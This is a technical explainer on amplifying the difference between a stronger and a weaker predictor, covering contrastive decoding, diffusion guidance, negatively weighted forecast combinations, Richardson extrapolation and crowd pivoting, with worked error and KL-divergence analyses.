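# When the Difference Between Expert and Novice Predictions Points Toward the Truth

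## What the expert-minus-novice contrast is and what it is meant to do

The expert-minus-novice contrast is the difference between the predictions that a more reliable source and a less reliable one make on the same questions. Amplifying the contrast means starting from the more reliable source's prediction and moving further away from the less reliable one's. Engineers have built versions of this step into image generators and language models since the early 2020s, usually to get sharper pictures or more coherent text. Whether it also brings answers closer to the truth depends on how the two sources go wrong.

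The step is attractive because the best available answers are often wrong. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled non-experts got 34%, with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Random guessing would get 25%. Answer keys also contain errors. An automated audit in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers in a medical test set as likely errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) cites an estimate from the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, are probably wrong.

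Anyone who trains or grades a system on such labels would like answers better than the best labeler's. Averaging more experts reduces the errors on which they differ but not the errors they share, and an average always lies within the range of the answers averaged. Amplification gives an answer outside the range between the expert's and novice's answers, so it can reach a truth that no average of the two can, but it can also end up further from the truth than the expert's answer.

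### The contrast for numbers

Call the stronger source the expert and its prediction E, and the weaker source the novice and its prediction N. The words are relative: a second-year student can be the expert in a pair with a first-year student. The truth, Y, is the correct value, which neither source need know. The contrast is E − N, and the amplified prediction is

E + λ(E − N)

where λ, the amplification coefficient, sets how far to go past the expert. At λ = 0 the result is the expert's own prediction, and at λ = −1 it is the novice's. Values in between give weighted averages of the two.

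Suppose the truth is 100, the expert predicts 110 and the novice predicts 130. The contrast is −20, so λ = 0.5 gives 110 − 10 = 100, which is correct. λ = 1 gives 90, which is as far below the truth as the expert was above it. If the novice instead predicts 90, the contrast is +20, and λ = 0.5 gives 120, which doubles the expert's error. In this case, averaging the two predictions (λ = −0.5) gives the correct answer. The expert is at least as accurate as the novice in both cases, so knowing who is more accurate is not enough to determine whether to move away from the novice's prediction or toward it.

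### The contrast for probabilities

Many questions have several possible answers, and a source spreads its confidence over them. Plain subtraction breaks down here. If the expert gives an answer probability 0.1 and the novice gives it 0.2, then λ = 2 yields −0.1, which is not a probability. The remedy is to multiply. Write e for the expert's probability of an answer and n for the novice's. For each answer, compute

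e × (e / n)^λ

and then divide every result by their total, so that they again add up to 1. This last step is renormalization. Answers that the expert favors more than the novice does gain, and the others lose.

This is the same operation as before, applied to the logarithms of the probabilities. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, that of 0.1 is about −2.3 and that of 0.01 is about −4.6, so each tenfold drop in probability subtracts the same amount. The multiplication above becomes log e + λ(log e − log n), which is the formula for numbers with log e and log n in place of e and n. Renormalization then shifts the log probability of every answer by the same constant.

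For a question with only two answers, log-odds are more convenient. An answer's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it is right and the probability that it is wrong. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds 0, one of 0.8 has about 1.39, and one of 0.2 has about −1.39. If the expert gives an answer 0.8 and the novice gives it 0.6 (log-odds 0.41), the contrast is 0.98. With λ = 1, adding the contrast to the expert's log-odds gives 2.37, a probability of about 0.91.

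A case with three answers, the first of them true, shows the whole procedure at λ = 1:

| | First answer (true) | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, e | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Novice, n | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ratio, e / n | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Product, e × (e / n) | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.05 |
| After dividing by the total, 1.175 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Amplification has raised the probability on the true answer from 0.60 to 0.77. Such an improvement is usually measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is the average, over answers drawn from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the approximate one. It is zero when the two distributions are equal. When one answer is certainly true, it reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability on that answer, which here is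 0.92 for the novice, 0.51 for the expert and 0.27 after amplification. KL divergence grows without limit as the probability on the true answer approaches zero, so a confident mistake gives a very large value.

The arithmetic would have been the same whichever answer was true. If the second answer had been true, amplification would have cut its probability from 0.30 to 0.19 and raised the KL divergence from 1.20 to 1.65. The novice, which gave that answer a probability of 0.4, would have been closer to the truth than the expert.

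### Where such pairs come from

The contrast applies most literally to two groups of human labelers. If 60 of 100 experts choose an answer, e is 0.6, and the novices' votes give n in the same way. If the novice group is small, an answer may get no novice votes, which puts a zero in the denominator. A trial on Diamond, a popular 198-question subset of GPQA, would make the contrast look better than it is, because Diamond keeps only the questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. That selection also leaves almost no expert errors to correct.

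Novices can also be too close to random to be useful. *REALM* (2026), a study of training on labels of uneven reliability, includes simulated pools with one reliable annotator among many near-random ones. Pooled random votes spread evenly over the answers. Dividing the expert's prediction by an even spread only sharpens it, so the contrast carries no information about the expert's mistakes.

A larger and a smaller language model are an easier pair to obtain. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) used a model with 13 billion parameters as the expert and one with 125 million as the "amateur", and chose each next word by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. They reasoned that large models have faults such as repetition, but small models have them to a greater degree. In their example, the large model leaned toward repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu"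 and gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, yet the contrast strongly favored "1961". It favored the nonsense token "NetMessage" even more, because the expert's probability of three in a billion was still tens of thousands of times the novice's. Li and colleagues therefore discarded every word that the expert considered less than a tenth as probable as its top choice, and most later versions keep some such filter.

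Moderate amplification can improve correctness as well as style. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) tested a 65-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model solved 51.0% alone, 57.7% with λ = 0.25, 56.8% with λ = 0.5, and only 44.6% with λ = 1. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, λ = 0.5 lowered the score from 72.2% to 69.9%. The best λ can therefore depend on the kind of question, even for the same pair of models.

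The two models can be two stages of one network. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) used language models that pass each word through the same layers repeatedly, with an early pass as the novice and the last as the expert. This raised one such model's score on GSM8K from 33.2% to 36.6%. At a fixed contrast strength, using the eighth of 32 passes as the novice gave 36.4%, while using the twentieth gave 32.9%, slightly below the model alone. O'Brien and Lewis had found something similar across model sizes, where a novice of 1.5 billion parameters improved results and one of 7 billion made them worse. A novice that is nearly as good as the expert seems to leave too little systematic difference to amplify.

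The contrast points toward whatever separates the two sources, which need not be accuracy. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) pairs a finished model with its own earlier version, from before it learned to follow instructions, to isolate instruction-following from knowledge. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on hate speech and steered a larger model away from the small one. Both uses are sensible, though neither pushes toward truth as such.

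Training a student model on human labels is related to earlier work by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they asked whether a strong model could learn from a weak one without inheriting its mistakes, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a large model on those labels. Their score, performance gap recovered, is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as a student trained on correct answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded confidence. Results on predicting human preferences were much poorer. Researchers at EleutherAI, an open-model research group, found the basic effect on all 21 datasets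 where they could measure it, but no modification that consistently strengthened it. They also noted that someone still has to check the student's answers against a better signal than the supervisor. The student in these experiments saw labels of only one quality, so it could not compare better labels with worse ones.

Adding that second grade also makes it possible to obtain a pair from a single student. The student is trained on labels from both experts and novices, each with a tag that identifies the labeler, and then answers the same question under each tag. Ho and Salimans (2022) used a closely related method earlier for image generation in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They randomly blanked out the label describing the picture during training, so that one network learned to predict both with and without it.

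With tags, E and N are both outputs of one network, so the contrast depends on what the network learned about the labelers. If it ignored the tags, the two predictions are the same and amplification does nothing. If it learned the experts' habits of phrasing, amplification exaggerates the phrasing, a danger that *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) raises for models that imitate individual annotators. One can check for these problems by scoring the student under each tag on questions with trusted answers. *Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations* (2022) reports such a test for models that could imitate each of their crowd workers. In two of the models, the imitated workers differed widely in accuracy. In a third, whose training blended the workers together, their scores were much closer. The training method can therefore remove real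 differences among labelers from the model's predictions.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built the starkest version of this contrast. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a systematic error when "Bob" did, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. They cautioned that a model's output might not separate the two names completely. The experiment shows that one network can learn to give both accurate and inaccurate answers. It leaves open whether amplifying the difference between them would correct an expert's mistakes, because Alice's training labels were correct by design.

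### One coefficient, several notations

Published formulas for the contrast look similar but use different coefficients. In image generation, the contrast is usually called guidance. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, define its weight w so that w = 1 means the expert alone, while Ho and Salimans use w = 0 for the expert alone. In the table, E and N are log-probabilities in the language-model rows and the networks' numerical outputs in the image rows.

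| Source | Formula | λ | Overall temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karras and colleagues, guidance weight w | wE + (1 − w)N | w − 1 | 1 |
| Ho and Salimans, guidance strength w | (1 + w)E − wN | w | 1 |
| O'Brien and Lewis, contrastive strength β | (1 + β)E − βN | β | 1 |
| Chang and colleagues, novice temperature T > 1 | E − N/T | 1/(T − 1) | T/(T − 1) |
| Yu and colleagues, novice coefficient a < 1 | E − aN | a/(1 − a) | 1/(1 − a) |

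Temperature is a number that divides every log-probability before renormalization, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the formula with novice temperature T, which both amplifies the expert-novice difference and flattens the distribution. With T = 2, λ is 1 and the overall temperature is 2, so the probabilities in the three-answer example become about (0.58, 0.29, 0.14). The ranking is the same as before, but the true answer now has less probability than the expert gave it. Since the overall temperature doesn't affect the ranking, only a user who wants usable probabilities has to undo it.

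### What has to hold

The case for amplification depends on three assumptions. The first, scaled error, is that the novice makes the same errors as the expert, only larger, as in the first numerical example, where the expert was 10 too high and the novice 30. The second, monotone skill, is that sources can be ranked on one scale and that, on every question, a higher-ranked source is more likely to give the right answer. This assumption fails in the three-answer example if the second answer is the true one. The third, the log-linear form, is that each answer's log-probability, up to a constant common to all answers, changes linearly with skill, so that a step past the expert continues the line from novice to expert.

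## Numerical predictions: the novice's errors must be a larger copy of the expert's

In the first numerical example, λ = 0.5 removed the expert's error entirely because the novice's error was three times the expert's. In real pairs, the novice's error may be three times the expert's on one question and half of it on the next, but the same λ applies to both. We therefore judge the correction by its average error over many questions. For numerical predictions, this is usually the mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily.

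### The squared error of an amplified prediction

Write e = E − Y for the expert's error and n = N − Y for the novice's. The truth cancels out of the contrast, since E − N = (Y + e) − (Y + n) = e − n. The error of the amplified prediction is therefore

E + λ(E − N) − Y = e + λ(e − n)

and its square is

e² + 2λ·e(e − n) + λ²(e − n)²

Now average over the questions. Let A be the average of e², B the average of n² and C the average of the product e·n. The average of e(e − n) is then A − C. The average of (e − n)², the mean squared contrast, is A + B − 2C; call it D. The mean squared error of the amplified prediction is

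M(λ) = A − 2λ(C − A) + λ²D

The first term is the expert's own mean squared error. The last term is never negative, so for positive λ only the middle term can reduce the error, and it does so only when C is larger than A. When λ is small, the last term hardly counts because it is proportional to λ². A small step past the expert therefore helps exactly when the average of e·n exceeds the average of e². Dividing both by A turns this condition into b > 1, where b = C/A is the error slope, the size of novice error that goes with one unit of expert error.

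M(λ) is a parabola in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives its lowest point and the error that remains there:

best λ = (C − A) / D

remaining error = A − (C − A)² / D = (AB − C²) / D

The error is a parabola in λ, symmetric about its lowest point. It equals A at λ = 0, so it equals A again at twice the best λ. Beyond that, amplification does worse than the expert alone, and the error grows quadratically. The curve is fairly flat near the best λ, so a λ of 0.5 or 1.5 times the best value still captures three quarters of the possible gain. If the best λ is positive, any smaller positive λ gives some improvement, but there is no limit to the harm from one that is too large.

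Suppose the typical size (root mean square) of the expert's errors is 1 and that of the novice's is 2. Then A = 1, B = 4, and C is twice the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation of errors | Error slope b | Best λ | Squared error at best λ | At λ = 1 | At λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 25 |

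The expert's accuracy is the same in every row, and so is the novice's, yet the best action ranges from moving a full step past the expert to taking a weighted average of the two predictions. When their errors have a correlation of 0.9, λ = 0.57 removes almost half of the expert's squared error, but λ = 2 more than triples it. At a correlation of 0.5, moving away from the novice's prediction or toward it doesn't improve on the expert's. When the errors are uncorrelated, the best prediction gives the novice a weight of one fifth, and amplifying with λ = 1 would multiply the expert's squared error by eight.

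In general, b is the correlation between the two sources' errors multiplied by the ratio of the novice's error size to the expert's. The correlation here is C divided by the product of the two error sizes, which equals the ordinary correlation when neither source errs in one direction on average. So b exceeds 1 when the correlation is larger than the expert's error size divided by the novice's, which is 0.5 in this case. Constant bias counts as error, so b can exceed 1 even when the random errors are independent. For example, if the expert is 1 too high on average and the novice 3 too high, with independent random errors of size 1 added to each, then A is 2, C is 3 and b is 1.5.

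We can find D from the predictions alone, because the contrast doesn't involve Y, but C − A depends on the truth. An expert prediction of 110 and a novice prediction of 130 give the same contrast whether the truth is 100 or 120. Estimating b therefore requires at least some questions with trusted answers.

### What the rest of the novice's error costs

The novice's error can be split into a multiple of the expert's error and a remainder:

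n = k·e + u

where u is unrelated to e, in the sense that the average of e·u is zero. Multiplying by e and averaging gives C = kA, so k is just the error slope b. Any pair of sources fits this description if u is allowed to be large. The scaled-error assumption is that u is zero.

Write U for the average of u². The contrast is e − n = −(k − 1)e − u, so D = (k − 1)²A + U, and the results above become

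best λ = (k − 1)A / ((k − 1)²A + U)

remaining error = A × U / ((k − 1)²A + U)

When U = 0, the best λ is 1/(k − 1), which eliminates the error for any k above 1. If a novice's errors are always 1.1 times the expert's, for example, λ = 10 gives a perfect correction. This requires u to be exactly zero, because λ = 10 also multiplies u by 10.

When U is not zero, the share of the expert's squared error that remains at the best λ equals the share of the mean squared contrast that comes from u. In the row with correlation 0.9, k is 1.8 and U is 0.76. The contrast has a mean square of 1.4, of which u contributes 0.76, so 54% of the error remains. Someone who measured k correctly but ignored u would choose λ = 1/0.8 = 1.25. That is more than twice the best λ and raises the squared error to about 1.19, which is worse than using the expert's prediction unchanged. Choosing λ this way increases the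 error whenever u accounts for more than half of the mean squared contrast.

The remainder can also appear without random noise, when the sources make several kinds of error and the novice exaggerates some more than others. If the novice makes one kind of error k times as strongly as the expert, amplification multiplies the expert's error of that kind by 1 − λ(k − 1). If k is 3 and λ is 0.5, the factor is zero and the error disappears. If k is 1, both sources make the error equally, so it cancels out of the contrast and the factor is 1 whatever λ is. If k is 0, only the expert makes the error, so the factor is 1 + λ and the error grows.

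For example, suppose an expert and a novice estimate the calories in photographed meals. Both use the same outdated nutrition table, which contributes a mean squared error of 3 to each. Both also misjudge portion sizes, and these errors are unrelated to the table's. The expert's portion errors have a mean square of 1, and the novice's are three times as large, so their mean square is 9. Then A = 4, B = 12 and C = 6, and the error slope is 1.5. The best λ is 0.5, which removes the portion error and leaves the 3 from the table, which no choice of λ can reduce. Assuming that the novice's errors are exactly 1.5 times the expert's would give λ = 1/(1.5 − 1) = 2, which would raise the mean squared error to 12.

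### Why a fully informed expert leaves nothing to amplify

The main objection to amplification is that a good enough expert has already made the correction. Suppose the expert's prediction, E, is the average of the true values among all the cases that look the same to the expert (the correct conditional mean), and that the expert knows everything the novice knows, including what the novice would predict.

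Consider one group of cases that look the same to the expert. Within the group E is constant, and so is N, because the expert's information determines it. The contrast E − N is therefore constant too. The expert's errors within the group average to zero, because E is the group's mean. The average of error times contrast is then the contrast times zero. This is true of every group, so it is true overall:

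average of e(e − n) = A − C = 0

Hence b = 1, the best λ is 0, and the squared error at any other λ is A + λ²D, so moving either toward or away from the novice's prediction increases the error.

The best weight on a novice's prediction can be zero when the novice is far worse than the expert and their errors are correlated. If the expert's error size is 1 and the novice's is 2, this happens at a correlation of 0.5. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023), a study of forecast combinations that give some forecasts a negative weight, has a related example in which the novice's prediction is the expert's plus independent noise. The novice again gets a weight of zero, however poorly informed the expert is, because the novice's error contains the expert's error at its original size and the noise carries no information about it.

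A positive best λ means that (Y − E)(E − N) is positive on average, so the expert tends to differ from the novice in the right direction but by too little. Let P be the best prediction possible from everything the expert knows, and suppose the expert has gone a fraction f of the way from N to P. Then P = E + ((1 − f)/f)(E − N), so the best λ is (1 − f)/f. If the expert has gone two thirds of the way, λ is 0.5. If the expert has gone too far, f is above 1 and λ is negative, which means averaging the two predictions. Even a perfect correction only recovers P and leaves the difference between P and the truth.

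The strength of the objection depends on the expert. A model trained to minimize squared error on plenty of correct answers comes close to the conditional mean by design, so the predictions of a weaker model with the same inputs should add little. If the training labels were faulty, the model approximates the mean label instead, and the proof doesn't rule out that this mean falls short of the truth in a way that a novice exaggerates. Human experts can fall short too, for example by clinging to a first impression. But b > 1 requires a particular kind of imperfection, which many imperfect experts don't have.

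### Richardson extrapolation

In Richardson extrapolation, a method from numerical analysis, the scaled-error assumption follows from a theorem. Lewis Fry Richardson introduced the method in the early twentieth century, but Christiaan Huygens had used a form of it in the seventeenth century to calculate π.

Draw a regular polygon inside a circle with a diameter of 1. Its perimeter is a little less than the circle's, which is π. A hexagon gives 3 and a twelve-sided polygon gives 3.10583, so the errors are −0.14159 and −0.03576. Geometry shows that doubling the number of sides divides the error by almost exactly four. With the twelve-sided polygon as the expert and the hexagon as the novice, k is therefore close to 4 and the right λ is 1/3:

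3.10583 + (3.10583 − 3)/3 = 3.14110

The error falls to −0.00049, about one seventieth of the expert's. The remaining error arises because the ratio of the novice's error to the expert's is close to four but not exactly four. Setting λ = 1, which goes three times too far, would give 3.21166, with an error twice the expert's and opposite in sign.

Many approximation methods behave the same way. They divide a problem into steps of size h, and for small h the error is roughly a constant times a known power of h, say h^p. A calculation with steps of h serves as the expert and one with steps of 2h as the novice, so k = 2^p and λ = 1/(2^p − 1). Romberg's method for computing areas under curves repeats the extrapolation, each time removing the largest remaining part of the error. For π, adding a polygon with 24 sides and extrapolating twice gives a value within a millionth of the truth.

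The user knows k before knowing the answer, because k follows from how the error depends on the step size h. The two calculations use the same method and differ only in h, which keeps u small. If the function has jumps or kinks, the error may not follow the expected power of h, and the guarantee no longer holds. For human labelers or trained models, no comparable theorem fixes k or ensures that u is small.

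### Negative weights in economic forecasting

Forecasters reached the same formula while looking for the best weighted average of several forecasts. The amplified prediction can be written as (1 + λ)E − λN, where the weights add up to 1 and the novice's weight is negative for positive λ. Bates and Granger published the solution for two forecasts in 1969. Their paper, reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010), used past errors to weight two series of airline passenger forecasts and concluded that the combination can have a lower mean squared error than either. Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger sets of forecasts in 1974, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the current general form of the weights, which assumes that every forecast is right on average.

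Radchenko and colleagues show that, when combining two forecasts, the weaker one gets a negative weight if the correlation of the errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller error size to the larger, which is again the condition b > 1. They also rewrite the combination as the better forecast plus a multiple of its difference from the worse one, and interpret that difference as information about how large a correction to make.

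In practice most forecasters set negative weights to zero, because weights estimated from past data performed poorly. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, tested such estimated weights on forecasts of US gross national product from four econometric models, with about 45 quarters of data. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, and the estimated weights were often negative. In one extreme case, the weights were estimated from only five quarters and ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The four forecasts of growth ranged from 3.3% to 8.5%, the combined forecast was −9.0%, and actual growth was 6.8%.

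Even when estimated from 20 quarters of past errors, the weights did worse than a plain average for seven of the eight combinations of variable and forecast horizon. The plain average's mean squared error was 17.6% lower. Forcing the combined forecast into the range of the four originals recovered only 6.9%, so the problem was not limited to forecasts outside that range.

Two of these models show why the estimates are so fragile. For nominal growth four quarters ahead, the better model had a mean squared error of 44.7 and the weaker one 63.9, and their errors had a correlation of 0.88. The formula then gives a best λ of 0.16, which would reduce the squared error by less than 1%. If the true correlation were 0.83, the best λ would be about zero, and if it were 0.93, it would be 0.54. With 45 observations, sampling error alone could easily shift the estimated correlation by that much. The best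 λ is less sensitive to the correlation when the gap in accuracy is wider. With error sizes of 1 and 2, moving the correlation from 0.85 to 0.95 only raises the best λ from 0.44 to 0.75.

Later work supported this diagnosis. *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* reports simulations, along with forecasts of the same economic series, in which the weights were so unstable that a plain average worked best in practice. Winkler and Clemen returned to the problem in 1992 with *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, which attributes the poor performance of such weights largely to their instability. If the estimate of λ is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, it adds its own variance times D to the squared error. Amplification can reduce the squared error by at most D times the square of the best λ. So using an estimated λ helps only if its typical error is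 smaller than the best λ.

One way to control negative weights is to forbid them. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that this is equivalent to scaling down some of the estimated variances and covariances before computing the weights. But the ban also rules out amplification. As a compromise, Radchenko and colleagues allowed negative weights but limited their size.

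The first simulation used a series in which each value was minus half the previous one plus noise. The weaker forecast repeated the latest value, while the stronger one used only the value before it. The best weight on the weaker forecast was −0.29, so the best λ was 0.29, which reduced the squared error from 1.25 to 1.107. Estimating the weight from 30 observations and preventing it from going below −0.26 gave an error of 1.123, which kept most of the gain. The stronger forecast was far from fully informed, because it lacked the latest value. The weaker forecast had that value but used it with the wrong sign.

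The same authors then used forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area from a European Central Bank survey. Actual growth fell outside the range of all the forecasts in more than 80% of periods, and even unemployment did so in about 40%, so there was plenty of room for predictions outside the experts' range. Yet unrestricted weights, which ran from −30 to 25, did worse than equal weights in five of six cases, in one of them with nine times the squared error. When they limited the total size of the weights and chose the limit from earlier data, their best-performing method beat equal weights in all six cases, by 9% to 54%.

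Most of that improvement did not require negative weights. With negative weights forbidden, the same method was still more accurate in all six cases, by 2% to 30%. Allowing them made a large difference for unemployment, especially one year ahead, but only a small difference for growth and none for inflation. The test covered only 16 quarters. It is decent evidence that limited negative weights can help, and much stronger evidence that unlimited ones are dangerous.

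### Pivoting

Crowd estimates are one case where there is reason to expect the novice's error to be a larger copy of the expert's. People who estimate something together often share much of their information, and averaging their estimates does not remove a mistake in it. Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, proposed asking each person for their own estimate and their guess of the average estimate that the others will give. The procedure, called pivoting, uses the difference between the two to correct the crowd's average.

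In this case E is the average of the people's own estimates and N is the average of their guesses about others. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, sets out the model behind it. Everyone sees some shared information that suggests a value s. A proportion p of the crowd also has private information, different for each person, and gives it a weight w in their estimates. The rest simply answer s. In a large crowd the private mistakes average out, which leaves

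expert's error = (1 − pw)(s − Y)

novice's error = (1 − p²w²)(s − Y)

People's guesses about others give more weight to s, since people who have private information expect others to have less of it or to have seen something different. The error in the average guess divided by the error in the average estimate is 1 + pw. This is k, and u is zero, so the best λ is 1/(pw). Suppose half the crowd has private information and gives it half the weight, s is 60, and the truth is 100. The average estimate is then 70 and the average guess is 62.5. The best λ is 4, and 70 + 4 × (70 − 62.5) = 100.

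This is consistent with the result about fully informed experts. Each person in the model reports the correct conditional mean given what they know. The average of those reports is not any one person's conditional mean, because it counts the shared information again for every person, so it stays too close to the shared view.

The organizer of such a survey usually doesn't know p or w. But neither can exceed 1, so the best λ is at least 1. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, Palley and Soll therefore recommended "minimal pivoting", or λ = 1. By the overshoot rule, when the best λ is at least 1, any λ up to 2 does at least as well as the expert. Rilling proved that 2 is the largest λ with this guarantee for all values of p and w, and proposed using it.

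Rilling compared λ = 1 and λ = 2 on data from twelve experiments, in which people estimated calories, grocery prices and the bias of coins, or answered trivia and predicted basketball results. Both had lower errors than the plain average in all twelve. For grocery prices, the typical error fell from 8.90 with the plain average to 8.32 with λ = 1 and 7.79 with λ = 2. The best λ in hindsight was 7.8, which gave an error of 6.14. Across the experiments, the best λ in hindsight ranged from 1.5 to 7.8 and was above 2 in nine of the twelve.

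The correction therefore pointed in the right direction every time, unlike in the economic forecasts. But the scaled-error assumption held only in part. Even with the hindsight λ, between 44% and 99% of the plain average's squared error remained. The highest figure was for early-round basketball games, where much of the outcome is luck. In crowds of about five people, sampling error in the two averages acts as u, and λ = 2 performed poorly.

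In the coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped most with coins whose chance of heads was near 50%, and least with coins that nearly always or nearly never came up heads. Both people's estimates and their guesses about others' estimates were too close to 50%, perhaps because they came to the task believing that coins are fair. To the extent that this belief pulled both answers equally toward 50%, it canceled out of the difference between them, so no λ could correct for it.

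## Probabilities: why a better expert is not enough

When a source spreads its confidence over several answers, one answer can gain probability only if others lose it. Amplification can therefore lower the probability of the true answer even when the expert favors that answer more than the novice does. In the following example the first answer is true and λ is 1:

| | First answer (true) | Second answer | Third answer |
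|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, e | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Novice, n | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ratio, e / n | 1.33 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Product, e × (e / n) | 0.533 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| After dividing by the total, 1.803 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

The expert is closer to the truth than the novice, with a KL divergence of 0.92 against 1.20. Yet amplification lowers the probability of the true answer from the expert's 0.40 to just under 0.30, slightly below the novice's. The expert puts 0.4 less probability on the third answer than the novice does, but three quarters of that goes to the second answer, which is also wrong. Amplification extends the whole shift, including the part toward the second answer.

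### The condition for a small step

Write KL(P, Q) for the KL divergence that averages over answers drawn from P, so that KL(Y, E) measures how far the expert is from the truth. Let Z(λ) be the total before renormalization, the sum of e × (e / n)^λ over all answers. The logarithm of an amplified probability is then

log e + λ log(e / n) − log Z(λ)

Averaged over answers drawn from the truth, log(e / n) equals KL(Y, N) − KL(Y, E). Call this the expert's lead over the novice. The KL divergence from the truth to the amplified prediction is therefore

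KL(Y, E) − λ × lead + log Z(λ)

The lead lowers the divergence in proportion to λ, while renormalizing adds log Z(λ). The first derivative of log Z(λ) is the mean of log(e / n) over answers drawn from the amplified distribution, and the second derivative is the variance. A variance is never negative, so the divergence is convex in λ.

At λ = 0 the amplified distribution is the expert's own, and the average of log(e / n) over the expert's answers is KL(E, N). The divergence therefore starts with slope KL(E, N) − lead, which is negative exactly when

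KL(Y, N) > KL(Y, E) + KL(E, N)

Convexity rules out an improvement at any positive λ unless the expert's lead over the novice is larger than the distance between them. In the example above, the lead is 0.29 and the distance is 0.41, so amplification fails. The best λ is about −0.2, a slight averaging toward the novice, which raises the true answer's probability to only 0.405. In the introduction's three-answer example, where amplification worked, the lead was 0.41 and the distance was 0.09.

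*Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Nielsen, 2022) studies the distributions that this formula produces. If the expert and novice differ, log Z(λ) is zero at the expert (λ = 0) and at the novice (λ = −1), negative between them and positive outside. Averaging the two sources' log-probabilities therefore gives a divergence lower than the average of their two divergences, while amplification always adds a positive term that the lead has to outweigh.

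When a set of questions shares a single λ, the same condition applies to the three divergences averaged over the questions. This matches the condition for numbers, where an error slope above 1 means that the novice's mean squared error exceeds the expert's by more than the mean squared contrast.

### An obtuse angle at the expert

The truth, the expert and the novice form the corners of a triangle. If the angle at the expert is obtuse, the squared distance from novice to truth is greater than the sum of the other two squared distances. Moving a little past the expert, along the line from the novice, then gets closer to the truth. If the angle is acute, the expert is already past the point on that line nearest the truth.

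KL divergence is not a squared distance, but it obeys a similar law. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof of an identity that holds for any true distribution. Applied to an expert and a novice, it reads

KL(Y, N) = KL(Y, E) + KL(E, N) + sum of (y − e)(log e − log n)

where y is the true probability of an answer and the sum runs over all answers. A positive sum corresponds to an obtuse angle. Each term multiplies the correction that the expert needs on an answer by the correction that the contrast offers. In the opening example the first answer contributes +0.17, the second −0.46 and the third +0.16. The total is −0.12, and the second answer is responsible for it.

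If the expert's probability for every answer lies between the novice's and the true one, no term can be negative. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, proposed this pattern as a reason to expect a student model to outperform its teacher. By the identity above, the pattern implies the stronger result that a small step past the student also helps, unless every term is zero. But the pattern is demanding, because when one answer is certainly true, the expert must give no wrong answer more probability than the novice does.

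If an expert's probabilities are already correct given everything it and the novice know, amplifying its difference from the novice doesn't help. Among cases that look the same to such an expert, y − e averages to zero for every answer, so the sum also averages to zero. The lead then equals the distance and the best λ is 0, just as for a fully informed expert predicting numbers.

### What happens when λ is large

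Satisfying the condition guarantees only that some small step helps. As λ grows, the factor (e / n)^λ outweighs the expert's probability, and all the weight goes to the answer with the highest ratio of expert to novice probability. That answer need not be the one with the highest expert probability, and its expert probability may even be very low.

Suppose the first of three answers is true. The expert gives the answers probabilities of (0.70, 0.29, 0.01), and the novice gives them (0.60, 0.399, 0.001). The lead is 0.15 and the distance is 0.04, so a small step helps. But the ratio of the expert's probability to the novice's is 1.17 for the true answer and 10 for the third, so a large enough step favors the third answer.

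| λ | First answer (true) | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

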